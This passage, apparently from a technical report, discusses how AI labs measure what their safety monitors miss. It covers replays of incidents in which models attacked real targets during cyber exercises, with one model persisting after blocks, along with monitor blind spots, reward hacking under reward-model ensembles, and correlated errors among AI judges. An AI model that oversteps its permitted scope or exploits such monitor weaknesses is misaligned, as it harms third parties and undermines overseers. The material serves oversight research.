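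The second scan covered only transcripts in which the first had found signs of internet access, so about 472 million others got no closer look. This is reasonable for finding more incidents of the same type, but it could miss a model that destroyed files on an internal machine, which might leave no web address in the transcript. A lab can search only the records it holds. Anthropic's count of four, for example, leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

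### Replaying known incidents

After a real incident, a lab can run the record of it through monitors that were not active at the time. This tests the monitors on a bad case that the lab might not have thought to plant. For example, Anthropic says it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

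Anthropic replayed the three July incidents through several overseers. The percentages are shares of the model's actions that the overseer flagged or would have blocked:

| Overseer | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers against cyber misuse | Caught (over 40%) | Caught (over 40%) | Caught (over 40%) |
| Classifier that checks an agent's actions in Claude Code | Caught (66%) | Caught (55%) | Mostly missed (7%) |
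| Offline monitor with second-stage filter | Probably missed (about 1%) | Caught (about 50%) | Caught, thanks to the model's own comments |

Anthropic also tested the live blocking monitors it had recently built to detect escapes from test environments, and they caught the behaviour reliably. This is unsurprising, since they target this specific failure.

The misuse classifiers caught every case in the replay, but they reacted within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments) of the instructions, before the models had done anything wrong. Anthropic thinks they reacted because the instructions described a hacking exercise, and these classifiers block hacking. They would presumably have stopped a legitimate exercise just as quickly. For that reason, Anthropic doesn't run them on cybersecurity evaluations, so their success in the replay has little bearing on whether Anthropic would catch the next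 incident there.

Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were a simulation, and the offline monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. However, removing the reasoning in every case would have missed the incident with the internal research model. The monitor caught that model only because its written reasoning mentioned the harm, and flagged nothing when the reasoning was removed. A lab could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and act on a flag from either. This would have caught all three incidents, but it would double the cost and produce more false alarms. Anthropic is working on making the monitor more robust and has meanwhile added another offline classifier aimed at incidents like these.

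Anthropic's staff made the same mistake as the monitor. In July, Anthropic wrote that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have relied solely on what the models said they believed. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said it was dealing with real systems in about 1% of its actions.

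The results also depend on what counts as a catch. Mythos 5's transcript had about 1,880 actions, so if the 1% refers to all of them, the monitor flagged around 19. The misuse classifiers can end a session after one flag, and by that standard the offline monitor also caught this incident. Anthropic does not count it as a catch, presumably because so few flags would be hard to distinguish from false alarms. A lab that publishes replay results should state how it defines a catch.

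Three incidents are far too few to estimate recall. Even if they were a random sample of all such incidents, catching two of the three would be compatible with a true recall anywhere from 9% to 99%. They are not a random sample, because a lab can replay only the incidents that somebody has found, and these are likely to be easier to detect. A fixed record also doesn't show what the model would have done after a block, so Anthropic let the models continue from that point to find out. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, whereas Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic ran too few of these experiments to know how often Mythos 5 would have got through.

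Simulated versions of an incident can provide more cases. Anthropic built a scenario based on these incidents and ran it 150 times per model. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of its runs, which gives about 123 bad transcripts for testing a monitor. But the monitor in the real incident wrongly accepted that the surroundings were a simulation, and a monitor that excused the model for the same reason in these runs would be factually right.

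### Auditing what the overseer passed

Unlike seeded tests, searches and replays, a random audit doesn't have to begin with some idea of what a bad case looks like. The lab draws a random sample of the records its overseer passed, and someone reads them. The share of bad cases in the sample is an estimate of their share of everything the overseer passed. If the reader finds none, the sample still limits how common they are likely to be.

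Suppose a share p of the passed records is bad. The chance that n randomly chosen records are all fine is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible after a clean sample, set this chance to 5% and solve:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n random samples contain no bad case, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n. The earlier figure of up to 35 bad transcripts among the contractors' 378 comes from the same reasoning, adjusted for a small population.

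At a large lab, an audit that finds nothing wrong can still leave many bad records undetected. If someone reads 10,000 passed records and finds no bad ones, the upper limit on the rate of bad records is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the overseer passed 100 million records, up to 30,000 of them could still be bad. At five minutes per record, the audit would take one person more than 800 hours. To lower the limit to 100 bad records, someone would have to read 3 million records and find nothing wrong, which would take 250,000 hours.

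A clean audit of 10,000 records can rule out a common problem, but it gives almost no information about recall when bad cases are rare. Suppose the overseer correctly flagged 500 bad cases in the same period. It could also have missed up to 30,000, so its recall could be anywhere from 1.6% (500 out of 30,500) to 100%.

A lab can get more out of the same effort with stratified sampling, which means dividing the records into groups and sampling each group at its own rate. Suppose that 1 million of the 100 million records come from agents with access to sensitive systems, and the other 99 million from everything else. The lab can afford to read 10,000 records and finds nothing wrong in any of them:

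| Plan | Read from sensitive systems | Bad cases possible there | Read from the rest | Bad cases possible in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample everything at the same rate | 100 | 30,000 | 9,900 | 30,000 |
| Read half from each group | 5,000 | 600 | 5,000 | 59,400 |

The second plan lowers the limit for the sensitive systems by a factor of 50 and roughly doubles it for the rest. This is better if a miss on a sensitive system does far more harm than a miss elsewhere. To estimate the total number of misses, the lab multiplies the share of bad cases found in each group by the size of that group and adds the results. Simply pooling the two samples would bias the estimate, because sensitive systems make up half of the records the lab read but only 1% of its traffic.

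Stratified sampling is only as good as the lab's judgement of where the risk lies. Before April 2026, Anthropic would probably have put its contractors' platforms in the low-risk group, if it had considered them. A lab therefore needs to sample every group, because it can't put an upper limit on the rate of bad cases in a group it never samples. The rule of three also assumes independent draws, so a lab learns much less from 10,000 records of 20 users' sessions than from 10,000 records from 10,000 users.

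These limits assume that reviewers recognise every bad case. If they recognise only a share r of them, a clean sample gives an upper limit of about 3/(n × r). The 30,000 possible bad cases become 60,000 if r is 0.5, and 300,000 if r is 0.1. If reviewers never recognise a certain kind of harm, the audit sets no limit on it, however many records they read. Using an AI model as the reviewer would make a sample of 3 million practical, but the limit would then apply only to harm which that model recognises. This is a particular problem if the model resembles the overseer, because both may miss the same things.

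A lab can estimate r by planting known bad records in the audit. If it adds 50 to the 10,000 and the reviewers find 40, r is about 0.8 for cases like those, though it may be much lower for subtler ones.

Reviewers can also mistake harmless records for bad ones. If they do this with one harmless record in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten records wrongly counted as misses. Scaled up to 100 million records, that becomes 100,000 bad cases that don't exist. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss before the lab scales up the result. This takes little time because there are only a few to check, whereas looking for overlooked cases means reading the whole sample again.

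## Can an overseer's own uncertainty show where it is incompetent?

Random audits take a lot of reading because the people doing them don't know where the misses are. If an overseer's confidence fell wherever it was likely to be wrong, a lab could read mainly the low-confidence cases and learn where the overseer is weak. This works fairly well for cases that are ambiguous to the overseer, but it often fails for cases unlike anything in the overseer's training data, which a lab is also least likely to have thought of.

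### Where an uncertainty estimate comes from

A classifier produces an uncertainty estimate with every verdict. It computes a score for each label, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the probability of "harmful" is p, the classifier's confidence in its verdict is the larger of p and 1 − p. A verdict of "fine" with p = 0.03 therefore has a confidence of 0.97.

A language-model judge can supply the same number if the lab can read the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "yes" and "no". Commercial interfaces often hide these probabilities, in which case the lab can ask the judge the same question ten times, with some randomness in the answers, and count the verdicts. Seven verdicts of "harmful" and three of "fine" suggest a probability of about 70% for "harmful". Ten identical verdicts show that the judge is consistent, but it could still be wrong every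 time.

A reward model outputs one number for each answer. The usual way to read these numbers is to compare two answers, A and B:

**probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))**

Rewards of 2 and 1 give A a 73% chance of being preferred. That percentage reflects uncertainty about which answer people would prefer if the rewards are right. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that a single score provides no principled measure of its own reliability. A reward of 2 could be based on thousands of similar training examples or on none.

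To estimate that reliability, developers often train several versions of the same model, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores differ. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of such methods, defines the reward as the average of the members' scores and the uncertainty as their standard deviation. Suppose five members score one answer 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and another 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0. Both answers average 1.0, but the standard deviation is 0.16 for the first and 1.16 for the second. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that takes less compute, uses one model and randomly switches off parts of it on each run.

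The last method measures how far an input is from the training data. Before reaching a verdict, a neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. The lab averages the representations of the training examples for each label and calculates the distance from a new input to the nearest average. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

**d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))**

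f(x) is the representation of the new input, μ is the average representation for a label, and Σ describes how much the training examples vary in each direction. Because the formula divides by this variation, a deviation of 2 counts as large in a direction where training examples typically vary by 0.5, but small where they vary by 4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the lab treats the input as unfamiliar.

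### Whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean

An overseer is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of its verdicts at 90% confidence are correct. The standard measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

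**ECE = Σ (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |share correct − average confidence|**

Suppose an overseer reaches 1,000 verdicts. In 800 of them its average confidence is 0.95, and 776 (97%) are correct. In the other 200 its average confidence is 0.70, and 120 (60%) are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.02 and 0.10, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036, which is good by most standards. The ECE would be the same if all 24 errors in the high-confidence bin were chemistry questions in Swahili and the overseer had got every such question wrong, because it compares confidence with accuracy across a whole bin, and a bin mixes many kinds of question.

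A low ECE is also weak evidence that an overseer avoids rare, harmful errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, cites the argument that a low ECE places no limit on the damage an overseer's errors can do, because the average ignores where in the range of scores the errors fall. The safety judge in Lee, Moon and colleagues' *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) had an ECE of 0.014 on one test set but still confidently passed 11.2% of the harmful responses in it.

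A more accurate classifier isn't always better calibrated, either. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several guard models, which are classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. It measured their ECE and the share of all test cases that each model got wrong with more than 90% confidence. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average ECE, at 0.0875. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable. A lab that chose its classifier by accuracy alone could therefore get one whose confidence is a worse guide to where it fails.

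Calibration tends to be worse on new kinds of data. *CorrectGuard* (2026) used a second model to estimate whether a guard model's decision was right, and tested this second model on 13 datasets it had not trained on. Every version did better than assuming the guard was always right, but the best pairing of the two models still had an average ECE of 0.206, a gap of about 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Scores this far off may still help a lab decide which cases to review first, but the lab shouldn't read them as probabilities of error.

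Some evidence points the other way. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that older image classifiers became far too confident when the images changed, whereas newer ones stayed well calibrated. The newer models were typically underconfident on familiar images, so a shift towards more confidence improved their calibration. This is encouraging, but it happened partly because two errors cancelled out, which would not happen in a model that starts out well calibrated.

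### Passing on the uncertain cases

Selective prediction puts uncertainty to work. The overseer decides a case itself if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a person or a stronger model. A lower threshold raises the acceptance rate, but usually also the error among the cases accepted:

**error among accepted cases = wrong verdicts accepted / cases accepted**

Take an invented overseer that judges 1,000 cases and gets 76 of them wrong:

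| Minimum confidence | Cases accepted | Acceptance rate | Wrong verdicts accepted | Error among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 50% | 5 | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 800 | 80% | 20 | 2.5% |
| 0.7 | 920 | 92% | 44 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 100% | 76 | 7.6% |

Plotting the last column against the acceptance rate gives a curve that rises from left to right. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the curve would be flat at about 7.6%. With a threshold of 0.9, reviewers who judged every case correctly would receive 200 cases and find 56 errors. That is more than one in four of the cases they reviewed, compared with one in 40 of those they didn't see. So using uncertainty to choose cases can make review much more efficient.

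The overseer made the remaining 20 errors with high confidence. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would catch 15 of them, but reviewers would have to read another 300 cases, and the curve doesn't show whether the last five have anything in common.

Recent papers add formal guarantees to this method for language-model judges. The judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) decides whether an answer is correct. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, it searches the web for evidence and tries again, and if it is still too uncertain, it leaves the case to a person. The researchers set the threshold using cases that people have labelled, so that the error rate among accepted cases is very likely to stay below a limit the user chooses. *SCOPE* (2026) does something similar for judges that compare two answers, and *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) for judges that choose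 among more than two.

An overseer can meet a limit on its overall error rate and still miss every bad case. If one transcript in 1,000 is bad, a monitor that confidently passes everything has an error rate of 0.1%, so it would satisfy a 1% limit with an acceptance rate of 100% and a recall of zero. This problem is smaller when a judge is comparing two answers, since either one could easily be better. A lab that wants to limit misses has to set the threshold on known bad cases and measure what share of them the overseer passes.

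### A guarantee on average

Conformal prediction is the best-known way to get guarantees of this kind. Instead of giving a single verdict with a confidence, the overseer gives a set of verdicts that is likely to contain the right one. The simplest version works as follows, for a guarantee of 95%:

1. Set aside some labelled cases that the overseer has not trained on, for example 99.
2. For each of them, calculate 1 minus the probability that the overseer gave to the correct label. This score is high when the overseer was badly wrong.
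3. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with n cases and a permitted error rate α, it is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, keep every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.7, the overseer keeps every label it gives a probability of at least 30%. A case with a 10% probability of being harmful gets only the label "fine". A case with a 40% probability keeps both labels, and the overseer passes it on.

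If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the first 95. This guarantee holds however bad the overseer is, although a bad one will keep both labels more often. It no longer holds if new cases come from a different source, for example because users have found a new purpose for the model or someone is choosing requests to get past the overseer.

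Even when the source stays the same, the guarantee is an average over all cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25. Like average recall, the guarantee can therefore hide a region in which the overseer is always wrong.

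### Why the average doesn't become a map

A lab would prefer a guarantee that holds for each possible input separately. For predictions of a number, such as a reward, Lei and Wasserman proved in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012) that no useful method can provide this from a finite number of examples without further assumptions. The predicted range would have to be infinitely wide at any input that has no chance of occurring exactly again.

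*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves a version for classification. If the permitted error is 5%, each possible label must be in the prediction set at least 95% of the time, whatever the input. With two labels, "fine" and "harmful", both must then be in the set at least 90% of the time. An overseer with this guarantee would leave at least nine in ten cases undecided, including obviously fine ones.

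A small enough region may contain none of the labelled examples. Two worlds could differ only in such a region, with the inputs there fine in one and harmful in the other. The lab would probably collect the same examples in both worlds, so its method would give the same answer for those inputs. To be right whichever world is real, that answer has to include both labels.

Strictly speaking, these theorems are about continuous inputs, and text is not continuous, because the same prompt can occur twice. Vovk notes that the guarantee is possible for an input that appears many times in the labelled data. That helps with common greetings, but long agent transcripts almost never repeat word for word.

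A lab could settle for a weaker guarantee, that the error rate is at most α in every region with at least a share δ of traffic. Barber and colleagues show that a lab can get this crudely by holding the overall error rate to at most α × δ. For example, if the overall error rate is at most 0.5%, no region with a tenth of the traffic can have an error rate above 5%, because 5% of a tenth is already 0.5%. They also prove that, for numerical predictions, no method can do meaningfully better.

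The number of labelled cases needed rises quickly as the regions get smaller. To limit the error to 5% in every region with at least 0.1% of traffic, the average error must be at most 0.005%. With fewer than 19,999 labelled cases, the cut-off in step 3 would lie beyond the end of the list, and the overseer would keep every label for every case. With exactly 19,999, the cut-off would be the worst score on the list, so the overseer would still pass on a great many cases.

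Naming the regions in advance does work. Vovk shows that if the lab calibrates each category separately, the guarantee holds within each one, and Lei and Wasserman obtain a similar result for any fixed division of the inputs. The correct label can also serve as a category, which lets the lab limit the error among harmful cases. But each category needs its own labelled examples. At a permitted error of 5%, the method needs at least 19 examples in a category before it can exclude any label. A lab that wanted to limit misses separately for 25 subjects in 40 languages would need 19 known bad cases in each of 1,000 combinations, or 19,000 in total. The lab would probably have very few from a blind region, because the overseer isn't flagging them.

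So a lab can't work out where the overseer is weak from a sound average alone. It must also choose regions of inputs and label cases in each, or assume that similar inputs have similar error rates. That assumption is often reasonable, but the lab needs a way to decide which inputs are similar. If it uses the overseer's internal representation, its measure of similarity may have the same weakness it is trying to find.

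### What ensembles of reward models can and cannot detect

The best-documented test of uncertainty as a safeguard involves reward models. When a model trains against a reward model for long enough, its reward often keeps rising while the real quality of its answers falls. Researchers call this form of reward hacking overoptimisation. If the reward models in an ensemble disagree about the answers that exploit a flaw, the developer can lower the reward for those answers.

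In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried this with ensembles of five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. They used a larger reward model in place of human raters so they could measure the real quality of the answers. They tested two cautious ways of combining the five scores, which were to take the lowest score or to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. For the two answers above, which both have an average reward of 1.0, the lowest scores are 0.8 and 0.2, and subtracting half the variance gives 0.99 and 0.46.

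Both rules practically eliminated overoptimisation when the system generated many answers and kept the one with the highest reward. With reinforcement learning, they reduced it on their own and eliminated it when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which made the answers noticeably worse.

Hahami and colleagues have since shown that these rules are versions of a single formula, in which r is the reward, E is the average over its possible values and β sets the degree of caution:

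**cautious reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]**

This is the plain average when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to zero. In between, it is roughly the average minus 1/(2β) times the variance. If all members give an answer the same score, every version returns that score, even if it is wrong.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that this happens in practice. At each of three sizes, they trained five language models from scratch, then made five reward models from each one for every task. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had almost the same accuracy on data like their training data. They disagreed much more about the answers of a model that had been trained against one of them, especially if they came from different language models. Ensembles whose members came from different language models also worked better. On one summarisation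 task, the summaries such an ensemble picked from many candidates beat the untuned model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built from a single language model and 85.3% for a single reward model.

But all the members of the ensemble shared some flaws. In a task about giving helpful answers, about 8% of the answers in the training data were lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the model's answers were lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member favoured each of these changes, so disagreement between members gave little sign of a problem.

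Each member's error can be treated as the sum of a part that all members share and a part specific to that member. Averaging over more members shrinks only the specific part, which is also the only part the spread measures. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for training. With a large enough ensemble, the trained model converges on what the average reward favours, including any bias the members share. Eisenstein and colleagues' test was more realistic than Coste and colleagues', since it used human preferences and examined specific flaws. Coste and colleagues' success probably depended partly on a setup in which errors were less widely shared.

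More recent methods have not clearly solved this. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction to estimate the uncertainty of each reward and uses that estimate in training. But the standard conformal guarantee holds only for answers like those in the calibration data. Training changes the answers, so a lab would presumably have to keep collecting new labels. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) cut reward hacking by 93.6%, but in toy tasks where an agent moves around a grid.

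*RewardUQ* compared four methods on language: two types of ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, and a statistical method whose uncertainty grows in directions where the training data contained few comparisons. No method was consistently best. In the two models the researchers examined closely, every method had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1. Gains levelled off as models became larger, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence. A lab therefore can't count on scale to improve its estimates. The researchers deliberately left out the effects of training a model against these rewards, which is where Eisenstein and colleagues found that uncertainty failed.

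### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

An overseer can be unreliable because a case is close to the boundary between two labels, such as a chemistry question that both a student and a poisoner might ask. It will then assign a probability near 0.5, members of an ensemble may disagree, and a lab can find the case easily. An overseer can also be unreliable because it never saw anything similar in training, and it may then assign a probability close to 0 or 1.

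A classifier can be more confident about an unfamiliar input than about any example it was trained on. Suppose it adds up the evidence into a score s and calculates the probability of "harmful" as 1/(1 + e^−s). If all scores in training were between −3 and 3, its confidence there never exceeded about 95%. An input unlike any in the training data might then score 8, which gives a confidence of 99.97%. This can happen because confidence depends on the distance from the decision boundary, and an input can be far from both the boundary and the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues give the same explanation for their ensembles, which all extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

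Defenders of uncertainty methods reply that a lab should detect unfamiliar inputs directly, using measures such as the Mahalanobis distance. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model whose distance-based detector found 95.5% of the unfamiliar inputs in a test, after training that included a separate set of unfamiliar examples.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that no such improvement removes the basic problem. A classifier learns whatever distinguishes its labels from each other. One trained only to tell cars from trucks need not learn what makes a dog different from both, so it may represent a dog much as it represents a truck. Li, Lu and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a random dog image as less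 familiar than a random image from the trained categories only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Li and colleagues also estimated how well any detector of this type could do. They trained a simple classifier on the representations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information that a real detector would lack. On the harder datasets it still couldn't fully separate the two. The distance measure improved by more than 10 percentage points on average when they kept only the most useful parts of the representation. But the parts that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for other kinds, and a lab can't know in advance which kind it will meet. Ensembles, larger models and training on sample outliers did not solve the problem.

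Theory supports a moderate version of this argument. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves that in some settings no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs, but identifies practical conditions under which it is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) adds that detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Li and colleagues' experiments used image classifiers. A judge built on a large language model has learned far more about its inputs than it needs for a verdict, which should help it detect unfamiliar ones. Still, the good results are for kinds of unfamiliar input that resemble what the developers prepared for. A 95.5% detection rate on those is useful, but it doesn't estimate the rate on kinds that nobody anticipated.

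An overseer may also judge many unfamiliar inputs correctly, so a detector that flags them all creates extra work. A more serious problem is that an overseer can be wrong about familiar inputs. If the people who labelled its training data consistently marked a certain kind of harm as fine, the overseer will be confident when it misjudges those cases, and its calibration will look perfect when the lab measures it against labels from the same people.

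A lab that uses uncertainty to choose what people review should therefore reserve some of that review for confident verdicts. Otherwise it collects new labels only for uncertain cases and never learns how often the confident verdicts are wrong. Suppose that each week reviewers read the 900 least certain cases and a random 100 of those the overseer confidently passed. After a year, they will have read 5,200 confidently passed cases. If none of these is bad, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the overseer is wrong in at most about 0.06% of the cases it confidently passes.

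## What do disagreement and agreement between overseers reveal?

When two overseers give opposite verdicts on the same case, at least one is wrong, however confident both are. A second overseer can therefore expose some of the confident misses that the first overseer's own uncertainty doesn't reveal. Agreement doesn't show that both are right, because they may have made the same mistake.

### Using conflicts to find misses

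The method is to run both overseers on the same cases and send the conflicts to a better judge, such as a specialist or a stronger model with more evidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that monitors A and B each read the same 100,000 transcripts, and reviewers then check everything that either one flagged:

| Verdicts | Transcripts | Truly bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 40 | 30 |
| Only A flags | 130 | 30 |
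| Only B flags | 110 | 20 |
| Neither flags | 99,720 | Unknown |

The reviewers read 280 transcripts and find 20 bad cases that A missed and 30 that B missed. They can then look for what these have in common. If 14 of A's 20 misses are in Swahili but only 2% of all transcripts are, A probably has a blind spot in Swahili. The share of all transcripts matters because most misses will be in English if most transcripts are.

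Lee and colleagues encountered a conflict of this kind when they trained a language model with the guard classifier WildGuard as its reward. They used two other judges to measure how much harm WildGuard was confidently passing. The amount stayed flat according to Qwen3Guard but rose in both training runs according to gpt-oss-120b, roughly doubling in one of them from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses to harmful prompts. Most of the responses behind the rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. No person checked them, so gpt-oss-120b may have been wrong, but the conflict identified a set of responses specific enough for someone to check.

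Some conflicts arise because the overseers have different instructions. If only one is told to count medical advice as harmful, they will disagree constantly without either having a blind spot. The better judge can also be wrong. If it has the same blind spot as A, it will dismiss B's correct alarms, so people should check a sample of the alarms it dismisses.

### How often two overseers miss the same case

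Disagreement between overseers reveals only the misses they don't share. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out how common shared failures should be. They studied a proposal to have several teams independently write the same safety-critical program and use the majority result, so that the other programs would outvote one team's bug. Their mathematics applies equally to overseers.

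Let θ(x) be the chance that an overseer misses bad case x, if we pick the overseer at random from all those that developers might build for the task. Two independently built overseers then both miss x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all bad cases, this gives:

**chance that both miss = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ**

The first term is the product of the two miss rates. The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard, so in practice joint misses are more common than that product suggests. This is true even if the two developers never communicated, because the cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

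The effect can be large. In each row of this table, an overseer misses 10% of bad cases on average:

| Chance of missing a bad case | Both miss | The two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for every case | 1% | 18% |
| 50% for a fifth of cases, zero for the rest | 5% | 10% |
| 100% for a tenth of cases, zero for the rest | 10% | 0% |

In the last row, the variance is 0.09, so the chance that both overseers miss a bad case is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Each overseer still has 90% recall, as in the first row, but the two never disagree about a bad case, so the second catches nothing the first misses.

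Adding more overseers and taking a majority vote can make oversight worse. Eckhardt and Lee show that this happens for any input on which more than half of the possible programs fail. If each overseer has a 60% chance of missing a certain kind of case, the majority of a panel of nine will miss it 73% of the time, but at least one of the nine will flag it 99% of the time. A lab looking for blind spots should therefore investigate alarms raised by only a minority of overseers, though it will have more false alarms to read.

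The formula above assumes that both overseers come from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the analysis to teams that have to use different methods. The variance then becomes the covariance between the two methods' chances of missing a case:

**chance that both miss = mean of θ for A × mean of θ for B + covariance**

For finding blind spots, a second overseer that differs from the first is more useful than any number of similar ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that what is hard for one method may be easy for another, so two methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose overseer A misses one tenth of the bad cases and overseer B misses a different tenth. They never miss the same case, and a reviewer can learn from the 20% of bad cases on which they disagree. Ten copies of A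 would still miss everything that A misses.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After a program passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

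Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of tests. But more than one program failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when numbers have limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Some faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the common mistakes.

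Knight and Leveson warned against generalising from one small application, and did not conclude that multiple versions of a program are useless. One possible explanation they gave is that testing removes the faults peculiar to one program and leaves the ones that programs share. If the same is true of overseers, the misses that remain will become more alike as labs improve the overseers.

### How alike AI judges are

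AI models seem to become more alike as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% for random guessing. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors agreed, even when the models came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. So a lab can't assume that overseers from different companies have different blind spots.

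If an overseer can answer only "fine" or "harmful", there is only one way to be wrong, so what matters is whether two overseers are wrong about the same cases. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because two accurate overseers will agree most of the time anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. For two possible verdicts, the simplest version of their measure is:

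**similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

Two independent overseers that are each 90% accurate should agree on 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 94%, their similarity is 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. They are then both wrong on the same 7% of cases, and their disagreements reveal only three in ten of each one's errors.

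Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 models, more capable models were more similar to each other, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, after controlling for accuracy. Without an answer key, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). This is a concern when a monitor and the agent it watches come from the same family, as Anthropic's offline monitors and agents do, because the monitor may accept a mistake it would have made itself. However, the experiment tested factual mistakes, not deliberate misbehaviour, and found a correlation without isolating its cause.

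Studies from 2026 have found the same problem in newer models. They express it as the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the actual panel:

**effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on about 29 of them.

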